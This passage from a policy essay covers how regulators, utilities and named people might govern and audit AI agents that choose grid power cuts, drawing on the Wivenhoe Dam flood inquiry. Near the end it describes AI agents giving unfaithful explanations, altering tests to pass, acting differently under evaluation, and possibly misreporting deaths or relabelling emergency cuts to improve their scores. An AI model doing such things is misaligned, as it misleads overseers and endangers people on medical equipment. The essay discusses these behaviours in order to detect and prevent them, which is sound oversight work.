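A lawful rule should override a developer's default because the regulator, unlike the developer, has authority over the public. A developer that finds the rule unacceptable can refuse to sell its model for that purpose, but it should not keep its own weighting of harms in place without telling anyone. Utilities can reduce the danger by putting the regulator's limits in ordinary software that checks the agent's commands before they reach a switch. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that covers such non-AI safety functions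 for AI-controlled equipment.

A checking program can block a forbidden command but cannot make an agent act when it stalls. The utility would also need a fallback that carries out the approved cut if the agent stalls, and tests that show whether it does. Britain already requires self-driving vehicles to pass a similar test, which Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test. A grid agent could take one before it first runs and again whenever its vendor changes the model.

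### Where a person should decide

Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to combine people and AI in infrastructure. Software acts alone where people are too slow, such as when balancing load within milliseconds. In steady operation, the software runs the system while a person watches and can take over. For high-consequence decisions, the software must wait for a person's approval. In a crisis, people set the goals, the safety limits and when the software must escalate a decision.

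This is a sensible scheme, but a power shortage can fall under several headings at once. Sharma and Pursiainen let software act alone to stop cascading electrical failures, yet they require approval for decisions that could do major harm. Disconnecting a district falls under both rules, and it seems best to choose between them by how much time is available. In the winter shortage, the forecast gives operators hours of warning, so a person can approve the plan. If a large plant fails and the frequency starts to collapse, automatic equipment has to act, as it does today.

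Keeping people in charge doesn't guarantee good judgment. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that AI struggles with events unlike its training data, but add that stress and too much information impair people in a crisis. Approval can also become a formality, which Reed and colleagues say companies must counter with training and procedures. If an agent recommends the wrong option in 1 percent of shortages and there are two shortages a year, its supervisor will see a bad recommendation about once in 50 years, and hardly anyone stays alert for that long. Utilities could plant errors in their drills to give supervisors practice at rejecting bad recommendations.

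### A possible division of labor

One way to combine the candidates' strengths is to give each part of the decision to the body best placed to make it.

| Who | What they supply | In the winter shortage case |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A ceiling on individual risk | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Regulator | The value of a statistical life and the priority list | $14.2 million, and hospitals stay on |
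| Utility | The medical register | 40 people in option A's district |
| Agent | Forecasts and a search for options | A 1 in 2,000 chance of a blackout under B |
| Named person | The power to override | The head of the control room |

The ceiling rules out option A, so the agent has to choose between B and C. That choice depends mainly on the price of lost electricity, which nobody has set, so the plan is incomplete. The regulator has to set that price too, and say whether the agent may weigh lost business against a death.

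The forecast has almost as much influence. At the Texas price of $35,000 per megawatt-hour, the agent switches from B to C once the estimated chance of a blackout rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,300. A vendor that supplies the estimate can decide the outcome without changing any official number. The regulator should approve the forecasting method, and someone other than the vendor should test it.

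The biggest gap appears when rotation is impossible. With only a ceiling on individual risk, the agent must reject A and choose B, and it would keep choosing B as the chance of a blackout grew. Even if all the deaths fell on the region's 8,000 ventilator users, B would not reach the ceiling until that chance was 1 in 375, when B would have 0.8 expected deaths, four times as many as A. The legislature therefore needs to set a ceiling on societal risk as well. A panel of citizens could advise it on both ceilings, since choosing them is mainly a question of values.

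With two ceilings, A and B may both be forbidden, and the named person still has to choose. The law should authorize this person in advance to exceed a ceiling when every option would exceed one, and should specify what to compare. Expected deaths would be a reasonable default. The plan for the Birds Point floodway likewise left the final order to one named official.

The same person should have to justify an override whether it starts a power cut or stops one, and the utility should keep a record of it. Letting anyone in the control room stop a cut but requiring a senior person to start one would be a mistake, because stopping a cut leaves the region with thin reserves. People may also find it harder to cut off a district once they know which one it is, as the experiments on identified victims suggest.

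### Emergencies that leave no time

One objection to a human override is that a grid can fail before anyone can respond. During the 2021 storm, Texas operators had only minutes to restore the frequency and no time to discuss whose power to cut.

People can approve a plan before the emergency. On the afternoon before a cold night, the head of the control room could authorize the agent to disconnect up to 20 megawatts from listed districts, for no more than 36 minutes each, until midnight. The agent could then act in seconds within those limits. If the shortage grew beyond them, the agent would need new permission, and the plan would have to state what happens if nobody replies.

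Some data centers already work under a similar arrangement. Emerald AI, which coordinates their power use, told Utility Dive that utilities and data centers agree on the terms in advance. The utility sets the maximum size, notice, frequency and length of a power reduction, and the data center sets "hard floors" that protect its critical work. Emerald's software looks for actions within those terms. Ventilator users have nobody to negotiate a floor for them, which is a strong reason for the legislature to set one.

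### Officials who would rather not say

A harder objection is that regulators may refuse to state the tradeoff. Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that societies often hide decisions about who will die, because deciding openly would conflict with the belief that life is beyond price. The EPA no longer assigns a dollar value to most of the deaths its air rules prevent, and California's staff report did not assess whether the 2019 power shutoffs had been reasonable. The Houston ruling on downstream flooding also gives officials a legal reason to be vague.

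Human operators can work with a vague rule because they fill it in as they go. An agent does this too, but the weight it gives each kind of harm comes from its developer or its training, and it may apply the same weights on every grid that runs the same model. If the regulator doesn't specify these values, the developer in effect sets them, despite having the least authority to do so. A legislature could discourage this by letting an agent recommend power cuts, but not carry them out, until the regulator has published the values the agent must use. Utilities that wanted the automation would then press the regulator to publish them. In the meantime, people would have to order every cut except those that automatic relays make.

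Dividing the work could also make it easier to avoid blame. After a death, the legislature could point to the regulator's prices, the regulator to the utility's register, the utility to the vendor's forecast, and the vendor to the person who approved the plan. Reed and colleagues describe a similar fragmentation in AI supply chains. The best protection is probably to keep one body answerable for the whole decision, whoever supplied the parts. The utility is the natural choice, as it is under British safety law. It can use its contract to demand better forecasts from its vendor, and refuse to run an agent whose rules it can't explain to the people it disconnects.

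## How an agent's choices can be audited

A utility can answer for an agent's decisions only if someone can find out afterwards what the agent did. One expert told Utility Dive in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why (Wilden). That is one person's impression, but *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* reports that three-quarters of organizations admit they don't fully oversee what AI agents do with their user accounts (Geller, 2026). If an agent shares a login with the dispatchers, the switch log won't show whether a person or a program disconnected a district. The inventory that New York ordered will show which utilities use AI, but not what a system did on a given night (Walton).

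### What a record has to hold

The table lists what an auditor would need for each decision, with entries for the winter shortage case.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A 20-megawatt shortage for six hours, with the weather forecast and medical register as they stood at 4 p.m. |
| Options considered | A, B and C, and any that the agent dismissed as impossible |
| Estimated harms | 0.2, 0.15 and 0.02 expected deaths, and the highest risk to any one person under each option |
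| Rule applied | Fewest expected deaths within both risk ceilings, version 3 |
| Action | Option C, with the time each switch opened and closed |
| Override | None, or who ordered it, when and why |

The options the agent considered matter because it can follow a good rule and still overlook the best choice. If it never looked for a way to rotate the cut, it would compare only A and B. Both exceed a ceiling, so it might fall back on comparing expected deaths and choose B, which has more than seven times as many expected deaths as C. The record should also name the version of the model that made the choice.

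The EU's AI Act covers only part of this list. Once its high-risk rules apply to infrastructure in December 2027, a high-risk system must automatically log events that help people spot dangers and monitor how it works. The Act sets minimum contents for the logs of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, but not for those of a grid agent. A vendor could perhaps comply by logging each command without the options, the estimated harms or the rule. The Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months, unless another law sets a different period. But investigators of the 2011 flood at Australia's Wivenhoe Dam were still hearing evidence about the engineers' records 13 months later.

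Developers will also have to report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other incidents. These reports would give a skewed comparison of options A and B. If the agent always chose A, the developer would have a death to report every few winters, provided someone traced the deaths to the agent. If it always chose B, the developer would almost never have anything to report. Auditors therefore need a record of every risk the agent took, including those that caused no harm.

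### Comparing decisions with the written rule

The most direct check compares each decision with the rule in force at the time. At Wivenhoe Dam, investigators had a written manual and could question all four engineers, but still found the comparison very hard.

The dam, owned by the public water authority Seqwater, stores drinking water for the Brisbane region and holds back floods. Seqwater's *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2009) ranked five objectives, from most to least important: keeping the dams safe, protecting urban areas, limiting disruption to rural life, ending the flood with a full reservoir, and protecting plants and animals along the river. Four strategies turned this ranking into limits on water releases.

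| Strategy | Predicted lake level | Main aim | Maximum release (cubic meters per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 meters | Keep rural bridges open | 1,900 |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 meters | Shift from protecting bridges to protecting urban areas | 3,500 |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 meters | Protect urban areas | 4,000 |
| W4 | Above 74 meters | Save the dam | None |

Moving from W1 to W3 means choosing who bears the danger. Small releases keep the bridges open for rural residents, but they leave less room behind the dam for more rain, which raises the chance of flooding the city.

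The lake passed 68.5 meters on the morning of January 8, 2011. Far more rain fell over the next few days than forecasters had predicted. On January 11 the engineers switched to W4 and released up to 7,500 cubic meters per second, which flooded parts of Brisbane. The Crime and Misconduct Commission's *CMC finalises examination of Wivenhoe Dam engineers' conduct* notes that the state's inquiry did not criticize that switch. The dispute was about which strategy the engineers had followed before the switch.

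Seqwater's official report dated the start of W3 to 8 a.m. on January 8. But the engineers had written or helped to write several other accounts, which *Advice of John Jerrard QC* (Jerrard, 2012) set out for the misconduct commission.

| Account | Written | Start of W3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the manual | January 15, 2011 | About 6 p.m. on January 8 |
| Strategy log | January 15, 2011 | Between 7:15 and 9:04 p.m. on January 9 |
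| Briefing for ministers | January 15–16, 2011 | By 6:30 a.m. on January 10 |
| Notes on a gate spreadsheet | By February 19, 2011 | 9 p.m. on January 9 |
| Official report | March 2, 2011 | 8 a.m. on January 8 |
| Inquiry's finding | March 2012 | About 7 p.m. on January 9 |

Records made during the flood did not support the official version. No situation report or log entry that the inquiry examined mentioned W3, and an entry from the afternoon of January 9 put operations at the top of W1 and the bottom of W2. The releases did not show which strategy was in use, because they stayed below 1,900 cubic meters per second until the morning of January 10, which both W1 and W3 allowed. The inquiry called them "intractably neutral". Someone who saw only an agent's switching commands would often be unable to tell which rule it had followed, because a cut to ten districts is consistent with many different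 rules.

The inquiry found that the engineers had breached the manual from January 8 until the evening of January 9. It also found that the official report's main author had assumed they complied, then inferred from that when they must have changed strategies. Any operator may be tempted to read its records this way when the law, as in Queensland, shields it from civil liability for following the manual. Seqwater supplied reviews by four experts, who found no serious breach and didn't question the report's account. The inquiry reopened its hearings only after a newspaper, *The Australian*, pointed to documents that contradicted that account.

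### A rule with two readings

The misconduct commission cleared the engineers of wrongdoing in August 2012. According to Australian Emergency Law's *What are inquiries meant to discover* (2012), the commission found that the manual was inconsistent, so people using different definitions would disagree about when each strategy was in use.

A case summary on a dam-safety website, *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, explains one of the conflicts in the manual. The flowchart led to W2 if the river was likely to stay below 3,500 cubic meters per second at one point downstream and 4,000 at another. But four pages later, the description of W2 required the engineers to keep the river below its natural peak flows. On the morning of January 8, those peaks were only 530 and 770 at the two points, and the engineers were releasing 940, so to meet that requirement they would have had to cut releases while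 the lake was rising. An engineer could therefore reasonably choose W2 based on the flowchart or W3 based on the description.

A utility can look for such conflicts before it gives a rule to an agent. Its engineers could turn the flowchart and the description into two small programs, run both on thousands of simulated floods, and list every case where the results differ. The case summary recommends a similar tabletop exercise, in which operators apply the manual to simulated floods.

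Operators can also break a rule without causing harm. Experts told the inquiry that the engineers had come very close to the best flood protection the manual allowed, the Mail & Guardian reported. But in *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), a judge of the Supreme Court of New South Wales found that the engineers had systematically failed to apply the manual, partly because they did not use rainfall forecasts as it required. The owner of a flooded sporting goods store had sued on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. An expert for the store had simulated what competent engineers would have done, and the judge accepted that the store stayed dry in one of those simulations.

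An appeal court reversed the ruling against Seqwater in 2021. It held that under Queensland law a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could consider it reasonable. According to Hearsay, a Queensland legal journal, the court read the manual as a practical document for engineers rather than parsing it word by word like a statute. It counted in Seqwater's favor that its engineers had kept to the senior engineer's strategy, according to Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in 2022. The claimants still recovered half of their damages because the other two defendants had already settled.

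An auditor must know whether the standard is exact compliance or any reasonable reading of the rule. People managing a flood need some room for judgment, but exact compliance seems better for software because engineers can test and correct the rule in advance. An agent that meets a case the rule doesn't cover should ask a named person, much as the 2009 manual required the senior engineer to try to reach two officials before departing from its instructions.

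Seqwater has since replaced the four strategies. Under its *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2024), Seqwater must store the predicted lake levels and flows behind each decision. A senior engineer selects the strategy, approves each release plan and makes sure that someone keeps a log. If these rules had been in place earlier, the inquiry would have had answers to many of its questions. Software can follow them with much less effort than tired engineers can.

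### Working out what price the agent puts on a life

A vague rule lets an agent weigh harms in its own way. An auditor can estimate the weights from many choices with the logit method, which researchers have used to study models' hotel bookings. Suppose the method gives a weight of −7 for each expected death and −0.5 for each $1 million of cost. Dividing the first by the second gives 14, so the agent treats one expected death as equal to $14 million. This is close to the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, so a regulator that had set that figure would have little reason to object.

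If an agent chooses consistently, an auditor can use a few close choices to narrow down the dollar value it places on preventing an expected death. Option C has 0.13 fewer expected deaths than option B. If the agent chooses C when it costs $1.5 million more than B, that value is $11.5 million or more. If it refuses C when it costs $2 million more, the value is $15.4 million or less. An auditor can't learn anything about the value from a choice in which one option is both cheaper and safer.

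Most estimates will be rougher than this. If the margins of error are 40 percent for the weight on deaths and 20 percent for the weight on cost, the price could be between about $8 million and $20 million. At two shortages a year, it would take decades to collect enough close choices to narrow that range, so the auditor would have to add simulated ones.

An average can also hide unequal treatment. An agent that spent up to $20 million to prevent an expected death in rich districts and $8 million in poor ones could still average $14 million, so the auditor should estimate a price for each group. The auditor also needs independent estimates of the expected deaths. If an agent spends $1.4 million to prevent what it records as 0.1 expected deaths, but the true figure is 0.2, it appears to pay $14 million per expected death prevented when it is really paying $7 million.

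Tammy Tengs and John Graham (1996) checked government decisions in a similar way in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*. They compared the costs and benefits of 185 American life-saving programs and found that the cost per life saved varied enormously. They calculated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective programs would prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year, roughly doubling the total. An agent that valued a life very differently from one night to the next would waste lives in the same way.

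Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman later objected that most of the environmental rules on the list had never taken effect, so the figures didn't describe what the government had spent. An auditor could make the same mistake by mixing an agent's rejected recommendations with the commands it carried out. The auditor should make separate estimates for the two sets, since a difference between them would show what the human supervisors had changed.

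### Replaying cases with the districts swapped

An auditor can also rerun the agent on a recorded shortage in a simulator, after changing a detail that shouldn't affect its choice. Suppose the agent disconnected a district called Northside and spared one called Southside. The auditor swaps the two names and leaves the wires, customers and medical equipment as they were. The agent should still disconnect the same physical district, now called Southside.

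Other details are worth swapping too, such as the order in which the districts appear or how well each district's engineer writes. Average income should make no difference unless the regulator's rule gives extra weight to poorer households. The auditor can also change which option takes effect if the agent does nothing, because several language models have shown a bias toward inaction.

Language models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the auditor should also repeat cases unchanged. If the choice changes in 5 percent of 200 unaltered cases and in 12 percent of 200 swapped ones, the swap probably accounts for the extra 7 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference would be about 5 points, so detecting a much smaller bias would take thousands of replays.

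A replay is only as accurate as its stored inputs. The simulator has to give the agent the forecast it had at the time and no later weather data. The auditor also needs the same version of the model, and vendors often retire old versions. A utility's contract should require the vendor to keep each version available for as long as it might be needed for an inquiry or lawsuit.

An agent can pass every swap test and still follow a bad rule. If it always disconnected the district with the fewest customers, swapping the districts' names would not change its decision, but it would cut off the same people every time.

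### Adding up the risk each person has borne

To catch a pattern like that, the auditor has to add up the risk each household has borne over the past year and compare it with the limit. The agent may already keep this total as a risk budget, but the auditor should recalculate it from other data. Many electricity meters record when the power actually went off and came back.

The two totals can differ greatly. Suppose the agent recorded two 36-minute cuts in a year for a ventilator user, each with a 1 in 20,000 risk of death, which puts her at the limit of 1 in 10,000. But a switch jammed during the second cut, and her meter shows that the power stayed off for six hours. In the winter shortage case, a cut of that length carries a 1 in 200 risk, so her actual risk was about 50 times the limit.

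The auditor should look at the highest totals as well as the average, and should visit a sample of homes to check the medical register.

### Why a clean record proves little

None of these checks can show directly that a rare disaster is rare enough. If a decision has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through *n* independent decisions without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

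(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 decisions without a disaster, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a disaster is about 3 percent. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 decisions, or 7,500 years at two shortages a year. If one disaster has happened, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of decisions, and showing the same thing takes nearly 24,000 decisions.

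A vendor whose agent ran a thousand grids could collect 15,000 decisions in seven and a half years. But the vendor would have to leave the model unchanged throughout, and the grids would have to fail independently, which is unlikely if they share a forecast. A simulator could run 15,000 shortages in far less time, but the results would hold only for the kinds of failure its designers included. For example, a simulated Texas grid built before 2021 might well have left out the gas compressors that stopped when utilities cut their power.

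A better approach is to check the agent's estimate for each step that leads to a disaster. The 1 in 2,000 chance of a blackout under option B might combine a 1 in 40 chance that a large plant fails that evening with a 1 in 50 chance that the failure then spreads. Over 400 similar evenings, an auditor should see about ten plant failures. If there were 25, the agent would be badly underestimating the danger, and the utility could correct the estimate without waiting for a blackout. The chance that a failure spreads is harder to check, because even 50 plant failures with thin reserves would lead to only about one blackout.

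### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Language models' explanations of their choices are unreliable, so asking an agent why it chose an option, though simpler, can't replace these tests. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often, but an auditor shouldn't assume so without testing.

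An explanation that an agent writes after a decision could have the same flaw as Seqwater's official report, because a model can easily produce a plausible account that fits the rule. The record should therefore keep the agent's explanation separate from the facts that other software logged automatically.

Auditors can test an agent's explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose an agent writes that it cut power to district 7 because fewer people there use ventilators. The auditor gives all the districts the same number of ventilator users and replays the case several times. If the agent still picks district 7 every time, something else was probably behind the choice.

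Agents also sometimes game the measures that people use to judge them. In coding tasks, for example, some have altered the tests that check their work instead of fixing the program. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation than in actual use.

An agent running a power grid could improve its score by estimating fewer deaths instead of preventing them, or by recording an emergency power cut as planned maintenance so it doesn't count toward anyone's risk total. Utilities can make this harder by having separate software estimate the deaths and by keeping the logs where the agent can't change them.

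### Who should audit, and what to publish

The utility can run the simplest checks every day, such as comparing commands with the rule and updating each household's risk total. It shouldn't be the only auditor, because it may be liable for whatever it finds. The vendor knows the model best but wants to keep the contract. The regulator should therefore choose an outside auditor, at the utility's expense, to estimate prices and run swap tests once a year and whenever the vendor changes the model. After a death or a large blackout, a separate body should investigate, because the regulator may have approved the rule that caused it. The Wivenhoe inquiry could examine the rule as well as the engineers' actions. It recommended that the new manual define how much discretion engineers have and when they may use it, according to the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research center.

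Nobody should be able to alter the records before an investigator arrives. Each night, the utility could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of the day's log, a short code that would be different if even one character of the log were changed. The log itself could stay private, and an investigator could later use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

The public should be able to see the rule and the value it assigns to each harm, the number of power cuts and overrides, the results of the swap tests, and the highest risk totals in each district. Utilities have good reason to withhold the locations of critical circuits and the addresses of people on medical equipment, but less reason to withhold the estimated harms of the options they rejected. California utilities already publish a comparison of fire risk and outage harm after each power shutoff.

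People who lose power have a stronger claim to an explanation than the general public does, but European law gives them a weaker right to one than it gives many others. The AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a high-risk system plays a main part in a decision that seriously affects them, but it exempts critical infrastructure. A utility could offer an explanation anyway by telling each household on the medical register how much risk the utility's decisions had added that year, how close this was to the limit, and how to challenge the figure.
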